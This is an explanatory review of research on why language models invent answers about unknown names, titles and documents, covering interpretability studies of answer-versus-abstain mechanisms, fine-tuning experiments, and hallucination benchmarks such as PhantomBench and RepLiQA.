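The researchers tested this by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question, although a similar intervention had worked in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that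 they had found only part of the mechanism.

A mistake about an academic paper shows how the default can fail. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not confidently name one.

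Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed these features far enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model abstained. When they strengthened the same features in the question about Batson, the model invented a paper. These features should have indicated that the model had an answer, but they were responding at least partly to the familiarity of the name.

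This is a single case, and the researchers chose to present examples where their method gave a clear result. It is still strong evidence about that particular mistake, because changing the features reversed the outcome.

### A contest between answering and abstaining

Abstention may not be the default in other models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question they compared the scores, or logits, that the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply:

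Δ = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

A Δ of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did. Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models were processing some information about whether an answer was possible. But they still leaned towards answering an average of 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

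The researchers then identified the attention heads and MLPs that most influenced Δ, typically about 5% of the total. Those that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention tended to act later, as a correction that was often too weak. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but also made the models abstain more often on answerable ones. Even with a thousandfold amplification, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. Amplifying the answer-promoting components just tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions.

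Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default unless it recognises the name, whereas in these ten models a tendency to answer builds up before abstention can counter it. The two findings may disagree less than they seem to, because features promoting a sport were also active in the Batkin question but were outweighed. Nguyen and colleagues also used different questions. Some had no definite answer, some concerned a passage that did not contain the answer, and some had a supporting document removed, but none relied on unknown names. The last kind resembles a user's question about a missing report, and it suggests that a model can detect that information is missing and answer anyway.

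### Why a partly familiar title may be riskier

A user might attribute the invented manual to the Environment Agency, the real public body that issues flood warnings in England. If the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku also applies to organisations and titles, the agency's name could activate the "known entity" features and suppress abstention. The model can also recall a good deal about the agency's work, which would give it more material for a plausible answer but no information about the manual's contents.

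Even a fragment of a name can have a strong effect. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe a prompt about a successful singer born in New York whose first name begins with "El". The correct completion was Elvis Crespo, but the open model Olmo-7B produced Elton John, who was born in England. They measure such an association as follows:

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output | s in the input) / P(o in the output)]

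Here s is a set of fragments from the prompt, not necessarily adjacent, and o is a piece of the output. If "Elton John" appeared in one reply in 10,000 overall but in one in 100 when the prompt contained certain fragments, the ratio would be 100 and Ψ, its natural logarithm, would be about 4.6. If we assume for simplicity that fragments act independently, their associations add up. The model gives the wrong name when that name's total is higher than the right one's, even if another detail in the prompt rules the wrong name out.

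In one of their examples, the researchers gave GPT-4o the address of a paper on the preprint site arXiv and asked for a summary, using an interface without web search. GPT-4o could not open the paper and described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous machine-learning paper that is not at that address. Pieces of the address triggered this answer, including the site's name and the digits for the year and month. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the researchers kept most of these pieces and replaced the rest of the prompt with random characters or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. They note that other famous papers from the period can come up instead. An address, like a title, can therefore lead a model to the best-known document that roughly fits.

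To test the effect more widely, Sun and colleagues kept half of each prompt, choosing the fragments most likely to trigger a particular hallucination, and replaced the rest in several ways. Across seven tasks, the same hallucination returned 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% in Olmo-7B. On the scientific references task, the figures were 30.1% and 48.4%. Olmo's training data is public, so they could check where the associations came from. The more often documents containing a trigger also contained the hallucinated text, the more reliably the trigger reproduced it, with a correlation of 0.72.

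Similar errors occur when a description, rather than a name, is partly familiar. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), a prompt describes Elon Ganor, a lesser-known technology entrepreneur. As associations build up across the layers, the model assigns most of the probability to Elon Musk. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested newer models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families on 2,925 questions about which scientist matched a full description. In the version that gave only names, hallucination rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The paper attributes such errors to a strong association that overrides the deciding detail, but infers this from the models' answers, not from their internal activity.

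Errors about familiar subjects may also be harder to train away. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave 12,293 factual prompts to two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified an error as associated if the change was large, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong links to, instead of Honolulu. Errors that produced a small change were classified as unassociated, such as giving an unfamiliar person a random birthplace.

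Associated errors closely resembled correct recall inside the model. When the researchers trained models to abstain on one type of error or the other while still giving their correct answers, the models abstained on 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones. Methods that try to detect hallucinations from internal activity had similar difficulty.

The popularity of the subject, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia page views, affected both the number and the type of errors in LLaMA-3-8B:

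| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |

Familiar subjects produced far fewer errors overall, so familiarity is not a disadvantage in itself, but most of that advantage could disappear if the model can abstain. If we apply the two abstention rates to the table, wrong answers about the least popular subjects fall from 95% to about 18%, and those about the most popular fall from 48% to about 16%. Associated errors would then make up about 60% of the remaining errors about popular subjects. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the rates come from separately trained models and may not apply equally at every level of popularity.

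Cheang and colleagues also measured popularity rather than partial familiarity. The training data contains many facts about a famous person, but may contain almost none about an obscure manual from a famous agency. A model might recognise the agency's name well enough not to abstain, yet know too little about the manual to answer correctly. The Karpathy case supports this idea, but the unknown-name feature's response to "20 Angry Men" casts doubt on it, because the model registered that title as unfamiliar despite its resemblance to a famous one. To settle the question, researchers would need to record the same features on invented titles with and without the name of a well-known institution.

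### From one word to a list of contents

Most of these experiments concern a single short fact, and many check only the first token of the answer. Geva and colleagues, for example, accept "Wash" as the start of "Washington". Chughtai and colleagues warn that their method for tracing contributions to particular words could be misleading for longer prompts, because models may store information on the tokens in between.

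Δ closely matches the eventual reply, which suggests that whether the model answers or abstains is largely settled before the first word appears. If the same is true for documents, whether it lists the manual's stages would also be settled before it produces any of them. This would not explain how the model arrives at the stages themselves.

A model may plan some of its content in advance. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, Anthropic's researchers found that features for possible rhyme words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A model inventing a table of contents might plan in the same way, so that "Recovery" influences the list before the model has written "Preparation". Or it might produce each heading only from the ones before it. None of these experiments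 traced a list of this kind.

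## Training experiments: where the invented contents come from

Interpretability researchers study a model after it has been trained. Researchers can also learn where a model's guesses come from by changing the training data and measuring how the guesses change. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers also fine-tune models during post-training.

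### Guesses resemble the answers to unfamiliar training questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model now several generations old, on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They estimated how unfamiliar each question was from the probability the model assigned to the correct answer before fine-tuning. They then prepared two training sets. In both, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in one set, but were split equally between B and C in the other.

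On new questions, both models favoured the correct letter when the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards giving each letter a probability of 25%. The model trained on Bs and Cs moved towards giving B and C 50% each, even when the correct answer was A or D.

Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". Training reduces a penalty called the loss. A model that cannot connect an unfamiliar question with its answer can still lower the loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have:

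P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

P is a single set of probabilities used for every unfamiliar question, sᵢ is the answer to training example i, and L is the loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, spreading the probability evenly over four letters gives a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, per question. If the answers are always B or C, splitting it evenly between those two gives a loss of only ln 2, about 0.69.

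The same thing happened on trivia questions with free-text answers. As the questions became less familiar, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers, while a model trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones abstained more often. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" replies attached to random questions, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the effect depended on which questions had those replies.

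Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each reply, gave similar results. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four letters averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when doing so scored 0. This supports the part of the incentive argument about training rewards.

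One of their examples is close to the case of the flood manual. *Sam and Friends* was a puppet show that Jim Henson made for television in the 1950s. Asked for its premise, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on ordinary plot summaries described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy named Jimmy. Another version, trained with a reward model that tended to give low scores to unfamiliar claims, described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right and much less detailed. The average share of true facts rose from 45% to 80% across all the plot summaries, and from 47% to 64% in biographies.

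A blind guess is the same for every question, so it can explain why the model wrote a plot summary of the usual length with almost no information about the plot, but not why the invented dog is called Sam. Some of the details came from the title. If an assistant's fine-tuning data includes confident summaries of reports that the base model could not recall, the assistant may learn to answer questions about the Harbour Towns manual in the same way.

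### Learning new facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning can also cause errors about facts that a model used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question 170 times with varying prompts and classed the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong.

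When they fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of known and unknown facts, it learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked before the model had learned most of them, then declined. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. For the equal mix, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Prolonged training on unknown facts alone did far more harm. Accuracy on facts that the model had previously always answered correctly was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% if it continued until the model had learned the whole set.

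Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to answer without any basis. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline, which fits this explanation. The model then answered just over half the test questions, and its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long training lasted.

Later researchers have confirmed the effect but dispute its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a drop of about 15 percentage points in a newer model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and similar trends in two larger ones. They then taught the small model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real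 places by 39 points, while the codes never reduced it by more than 4. Accuracy fell further when the new names more closely resembled real ones inside the model.

If the model were learning to answer without a basis, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old facts about similar names. Their test does not fully rule out the earlier explanation, because a model could learn to answer freely about strange codes without changing how it treats ordinary names. The test also measures the loss of known facts, whereas Kang and colleagues studied guesses about unfamiliar ones, so it does not contradict their finding about blind guesses. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model when its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself.

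Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, then fine-tuned models on combinations of known and unknown details. The models hallucinated most when every example of one kind of detail was unknown, even if there were few such examples. In those cases, they paid less attention to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. Errors also spread more through similar wording than through shared meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

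If the model attends less to the name, its answer should depend more on phrases such as "what are the five stages in", which would favour generic contents. But the link between attention and errors is imperfect. When the researchers penalised changes in attention, accuracy on real-world questions improved even though attention to names fell further. Training on some known facts at the end restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the model still held the old facts but had become worse at retrieving them.

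A model can also apply newly learned information where it does not belong. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) calls this "priming" and describes two training methods that reduce it by 50% to 95%. Fine-tuning an assistant on an organisation's latest manual could therefore make the assistant less reliable about older manuals with similar titles, though none of these experiments used whole documents.

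### Models learn the general pattern first

Training a model from scratch shows when the domain prior appears. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace, employer and other detail was in the whole population. At that point they predicted as well as possible without information about any individual, as the averaging account would suggest. Their performance then stayed level until they began to connect details with individuals, which took longer when there were more people to learn about. As soon as they did, they became overconfident about people not in the training data.

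A name can make such guesses more specific. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and linked certain details to their surnames with a strength, ρ, from 0 (no link) to 1 (the surname determines the detail). They trained models of several sizes on some of these people and taught them to reply "I don't know" about others. The stronger the link, the less often the models abstained when asked about new people, and larger models did no better.

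At ρ = 0.9, a guess from the surname would be right at least nine times in ten, so the guess is reasonable, but the model wrongly presents it as a fact about that person. The words "Flood Warden" predict a manual's three phases in much the same way. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and other large models on real questions. The models were more confident and more consistent when the things named in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, even if the answer was wrong. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not control those models' training data.

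Common patterns can even displace details that were in the training data. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), five fine-tuned models hallucinated more the more one pattern outnumbered another, and the larger models were worse. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a similar effect in Olmo. A model that had trained on a manual with an unusual chapter order might therefore still list the chapters in the standard order.

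### Whether different models invent the same things

If models learn similar patterns from similar data, their inventions should be similar. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, tested this with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, all since superseded. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept in a subject such as physics or law and marked one of the four choices as correct. Another model then answered it with no other information.

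The models matched the marked choice on 54% of the questions they answered, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In a second version, the question writer first wrote a paragraph about the concept and based the question on it. Agreement rose to 86%, although the answering model never received the paragraph.

The researchers looked for simpler explanations:

- Length gave some clues. In the paragraph-based questions, the marked choice was often the longest, but always picking the longest would not have produced 86%.
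- Three of the researchers answered 340 questions themselves and did much worse than the models, so the answers were not obvious to a person.
- Choosing whichever answer a model found most probable without seeing the other choices was right only about a third of the time on the questions written without a paragraph. The models must also have used comparisons between the choices.
- Earlier text seemed to help. When a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier for other models to answer, and so were longer questions.
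- Older models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored close to chance. Base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their chat versions, so neither size nor chat training explains the agreement.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the cause is similar pretraining data, but they could not check because most of the companies had not published theirs. The effect also appeared in fiction. One question was about a message hidden in an antique locket that a character called Sarah had found in a basement, and the marked answer was "A secret code". Agreement on the story questions was 54%, and rose only to 58% when the question writer had written the story first.

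Two models are much more likely to agree when choosing from four options than when each invents an answer independently. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for a dissertation title, they got three different titles, all in the right field. Two assistants might agree that the Harbour Towns manual begins with preparation but disagree about how many properties each warden should cover. Agreement between them would be weak evidence that either had information about the manual, which matters for methods of detecting fabrication.

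### How much a guess gets right

Researchers can measure this with a closed-book baseline, in which a model answers questions about a document without receiving it. *RepLiQA*, by Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), is well suited to this because people wrote its 17,954 documents about imaginary events, people and places. The researchers withheld the documents from six models and, for comparison, did the same with TriviaQA, whose answers are widely available online. All figures are percentages:

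| Model, without the document | TriviaQA: exact answers | RepLiQA: exact answers | RepLiQA: recall | RepLiQA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2 | 0.02 | 34.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 0.68 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.7 | 0.58 | 16.8 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5 | 0.16 | 19.4 | 10.7 |
| Mistral Large | 27.8 | 0.07 | 26.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral Small | 58.4 | 0.32 | 23.2 | 14.1 |

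Recall is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply, and precision is the share of words in the reply that also appear in the correct answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest recall and the lowest precision, which is consistent with long replies. Both measures can score a guess too highly, because repeating a name from the question can count as a match. The exact-match scores are too strict, since a correct answer written as a full sentence may not count.

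In another closed-book baseline, from Gekhman and colleagues, models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the questions about unknown facts, even after fine-tuning. The questions in both studies were about specific details, and RepLiQA's question writers had instructions to be specific, so a guess at a flood manual's main headings would probably be more accurate.

Monteiro and colleagues also asked questions that the documents did not answer. The models abstained more often when they had the document than when they did not, although the instructions allowed them to abstain in both cases.

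Some of the closed-book guesses were partly right. GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked, without the document, what a fictional Dr. Moreno had noted about lack of sleep and mental health. It answered, as the document did, that lack of sleep can increase the risk of disorders such as depression and anxiety, then added claims about impaired thinking, neurotransmitters and stress hormones. Another question was about the act a man had performed at a warm-up event, and it mentioned that he held a record in pogo-stick jumping. The model correctly answered pogo-stick jumping, but added that he leapt over twenty people in a row.

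A reader might well doubt the twenty people. The reply about Dr. Moreno is harder to fault, because a search would confirm that poor sleep is linked to depression and anxiety. But to check whether Dr. Moreno said it, the reader would need the document, and someone who had it might not have asked the model.

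## Tests with invented names and false premises

Monteiro and colleagues needed almost 18,000 specially written documents to measure how much of a model's guess about an unseen document is correct. Testing only whether a model will guess at all does not require such documents. Researchers can ask about a name that refers to nothing, so any detail in the reply is invented and nobody has to prepare the right answers. They can also ask about the same name in several ways to find out which questions lead to fabrication. Most of the names in these tests belong to made-up events, diseases, species or products, and few look like the title of a report or manual.

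### Making up the names

PhantomBench is the largest of these tests. Jung and Gonen built its 62,411 names with scripts that recombine pieces of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are terms (general concepts such as diseases and legal ideas) and 25,510 are entities (particular events, places and creative works).

To invent a term, the script takes a real one, such as "nuclear chemistry", and replaces half of its words. Each replacement is either a word from another real term or a blend of two words. For example, blending "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" gives "entermolecule chemistry". The script splits words at common prefixes and suffixes so that the blends look natural. Medical terms such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "hemophilia lymphoma" make up almost half of the benchmark.

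To invent an entity's name, the script counts short word sequences in the real names of each category. It uses frequent sequences, such as "Methods in" for conferences or "Battle for" for historical events, as structural patterns, and rarer ones, such as "Intelligent Human" and "Wagner", as subject phrases. Joining a pattern to a phrase gives "Methods in Intelligent Human" or "Battle for Wagner". "Harbour Towns Flood Warden Manual" is built in much the same way, with subject words attached to a category label.

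The researchers then searched a huge collection of text for each name, in four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any name that appeared. This check can miss real events because the collection has nothing later than 2023 and an exact search overlooks an event that people usually call something slightly different.

Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the names from 1 to 5. Invented terms scored 3.89 for plausibility and rare real ones 3.50, a difference that could be due to chance. Invented entities were about as plausible as real ones but scored clearly lower for specificity (2.64 against 3.62). For example, "Delta Air train crash" reads more like a loose description than a name, and a model might treat it as a reference to a real accident.

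*HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, has two tests of the same kind. One combines parts of existing names for animals, plants and medicines, then puts the result in prompts such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Like a category label, the word "animal" indicates what kind of answer to give. In the other, language models make up names of businesses, events and products, and the tested model has to explain them. Zhou and colleagues found that models partly share each other's inventions, so these names may seem unusually natural to the tested model. But people do sometimes ask one chatbot about a title that another invented, and the test resembles that situation.

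### What counts as a hallucination

Jung and Gonen asked about four properties of each name, with several wordings for each:

- Existence: "Is 'X' a real thing?" or "Does the term 'X' actually exist?"
- Meaning: "What does 'X' refer to?"
- Date: "When did 'X' debut?"
- Place: "Where was 'X' discovered?"

For some of the terms, they also asked where the name comes from (etymology), what the thing is for (application) and how it compares with other concepts (relation).

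Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that were not abstentions. Four people also classified 120 of the replies to check these judgments. The model's classifications matched the group's at least as well as any one person's matched those of the other three. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so it judged its own replies.

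The measure has two weaknesses. It counts a one-sentence guess and a full page of invention equally. It also treats all information about an invented name as hallucination, which is sometimes harsh. Levamisole is a drug, so a doctor could reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a skin inflammation that it causes. The test counts this reading as a hallucination if a model gives it without a caveat, even though the model has only combined the meanings of two words. Counting such answers probably raises the rates more for questions about meaning than for questions about dates or places.

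### Large differences between models

The six core models are all small open ones, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Their hallucination rates, in percent, averaged over the 17 categories of names, were:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
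| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

Hallucination rates depend far more on the model than on the question. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B, and over four times as often as its predecessor, Gemma 2 9B. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the disaster a second name. Mistral 7B described a collision involving an airport shuttle train in Los Angeles and dated it to 1 November 2017.

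Gemma 3 also raises the averages considerably. Without it, the rate is 10.2% for questions about existence and 22.8% for questions about meaning, so the second is still more than double the first.

The category closest to document titles contains 441 names of creative works and places, such as "Rock The Great Crime". Its averages were 18.1% for existence and 29.4% for meaning, close to those for the whole benchmark. These results don't suggest that titles are a special case, but a song title gives a model much less information about the contents than a manual's title does.

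### Asking whether it exists

The question "What does 'X' refer to?" presupposes that X exists, while "Is 'X' a real thing?" does not. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when the user's wording assumes existence. The averages fit this conclusion, but the two kinds of question also differ in other ways. Asking whether a term "actually" exists hints that it may not, and it calls for a yes or no instead of a description. A prompt such as "What is X, if there is such a thing?" would help to separate these effects, but the published examples include nothing like it.

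Llama 3.1 8B is an exception to the general pattern. It accepted invented names as real in 10.0% of questions about existence, but hallucinated in 1.4% of questions about dates and 4.0% of questions about places. The gap was wider for legal terms, at 28.1% for existence and 1.8% for dates. The scoring may explain part of this, because a reply that no date is associated with a term counts as an abstention even if it implies the term is real.

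Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger commercial model that Google has since replaced, hallucinated in 2.8% of questions about whether an invented term existed, but in 35.0% of questions about what the term meant. For invented events and works, the two rates were almost equal, at 29.3% and 28.6%. A user who asks such a model whether the Harbour Towns manual exists, to check that the title isn't invented, could therefore get a false yes more than a quarter of the time.

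### Why "what" draws more invention than "when"

Presupposition cannot explain all the differences in hallucination rate between questions. "When did 'X' debut?" and "What does 'X' refer to?" equally presuppose that X exists, but the average rate was 22.0% for dates and 33.4% for meanings. Questions about etymology, application and relation also led to more hallucination than those about dates and places.

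Jung and Gonen suggest that the looser questions accept a wider range of plausible answers. A question about when something happened needs a date, but almost any sensible sentence could describe what something is for. They did not test this conjecture by asking a tight and a loose version of the same question. The looser questions also often presuppose more. "What problem was 'X' specifically designed to solve?" presupposes that somebody designed X for a purpose, and another prompt, about how X differs from "its predecessor", presupposes that it had one.

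A model may also build its answer from the name itself. It can put together a meaning for "hemophilia lymphoma" from the two words, but neither word points to a year. Two groups of medical names in the benchmark offer a rough comparison. The published examples from one group are single coined words, such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea", while those from the other combine real words, as in "myelopathy carcinomas". When asked for the meaning, the six models averaged 22.1% on the first group and 47.0% on the second, and all six did worse on the second. The difference is large, but the groups come from different sources and may differ in other ways, and some of the answers may be reasonable readings of the kind discussed for "levamisole dermatitis".

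Questions about location offer a further hint. Their answers are as tightly constrained as dates, but a name often suggests the location, as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" does. On a sample of 1,200 invented entities, three of the six core models hallucinated more when asked where something was than when asked what it was.

If the wording of the name matters this much, a descriptive title such as "Harbour Towns Flood Warden Manual" should lead to more fabrication than a reference code. A model might also reply that it has no publication date for the manual, then summarise the manual's advice in its next answer.

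### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Bigger models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen 3 family, hallucination generally fell as size grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had low rates on existence and high ones on everything else. These figures, again in percent, come from samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities:

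| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Entities: existence | Entities: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 8.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 3.9 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 15.2 | 66.8 |
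| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 |

At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted about one in 25 invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained more than half of the terms when asked what they meant.

More reasoning did not make GPT-OSS worse. Its hallucination rates were lower at the medium setting than at the low one, but Jung and Gonen could score only the replies that reached a final answer, and longer reasoning often ran into the length limit. For the meaning of terms, 80.5% of the medium replies finished. Even if every unfinished reply had ended in a hallucination, the rate would have been about 52.5%, just under the 54.8% at the low setting. For the place of terms, only 24.5% finished, so the lower rate there could be due to which replies dropped out. At the high setting, almost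 no replies finished.

The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models is also loose, because the models differ in maker, size and training data. Gemma 3 12B did worse than any of the reasoning models on most questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, unknown answers or missing necessary details. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train these models to reason. Larger size helped little. The 24% covers every kind of unanswerable question in the benchmark, so it does not measure the effect on questions about invented names specifically.

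A reasoning model may detect that a question has no answer and still not abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models often fail to say that a problem is unsolvable even when their internal states indicate it. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in ordinary models, whose tendency to abstain was present but too weak.

Specialist training gave mixed results. Jung and Gonen compared three medical and legal models with general ones, using invented terms from the relevant field and the four basic questions:

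| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

SaulLM's extra training seems to have made it readier to explain whatever sounds like law, including "reversion nullius", which is not a legal term. Three pairs are too few to show whether the difference comes from the field, the base model or the training method. Still, a similar risk for documents is plausible, because a model with strong expectations about emergency planning would have more to say about a flood manual that does not exist.

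### Caution that does not discriminate

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% on PhantomBench. To find out whether models abstain selectively, Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts. Most models abstained much more often on invented concepts. But the three with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than others on real concepts, so some of their success probably comes from abstaining more often in general.

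The comparison with rare real names matters more for obscure documents. The correlation of 0.755 comes from 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. It means only that the two abstention rates rise and fall together, so their levels could still differ. When models abstained, they expressed uncertainty, suggested a typing error or asked for context in roughly the same proportions for invented and rare names. With common names, they more often treated the thing as real but replied that the detail did not apply.

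Abstentions can also contain invented claims. The researchers checked some by hand, and nearly half of those that made specific claims about related matters got something wrong. Qwen 3 8B, for example, replied that the "Delta Air train crash" did not appear to be a well-documented event, but then added, apparently without any basis, that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

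For a document, the equivalent would be a model replying that it has no information about the Harbour Towns manual, then recommending a similar handbook that does not exist. The initial disclaimer might well make the user trust the second title more.

### Anthropic's paired questions

Companies also test their newest commercial models for this. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic describes a set of questions about made-up concepts, fictional theories and non-existent research. Each premise is tested with a direct question ("Does X exist?") and an indirect one that assumes the premise is valid ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic calls a model dishonest if it rejects the premise when asked directly but goes along with it when asked indirectly, because the model then contradicts what it appears to believe.

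This interpretation assumes that the answer to the direct question reveals a belief. The indirect question may instead produce a different calculation. "How is X typically applied?" makes an explanation of X the likely continuation, and the doubt about X has too little influence to prevent it. The test measures the inconsistency well under either interpretation, but it cannot show which is right.

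The April definition also doesn't count a model as dishonest when it accepts the premise in both forms, because the model is mistaken but consistent. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic instead reports an honesty rate, the share of false premises that a model rejects in both forms. Suppose a model rejects 80 of 100 false premises in both forms, accepts 12 only in the indirect form and accepts 8 in both. Its honesty rate is 80%, and it is dishonest on 12% of the premises by the April definition, but a user who asks indirectly gets an invention 20% of the time.

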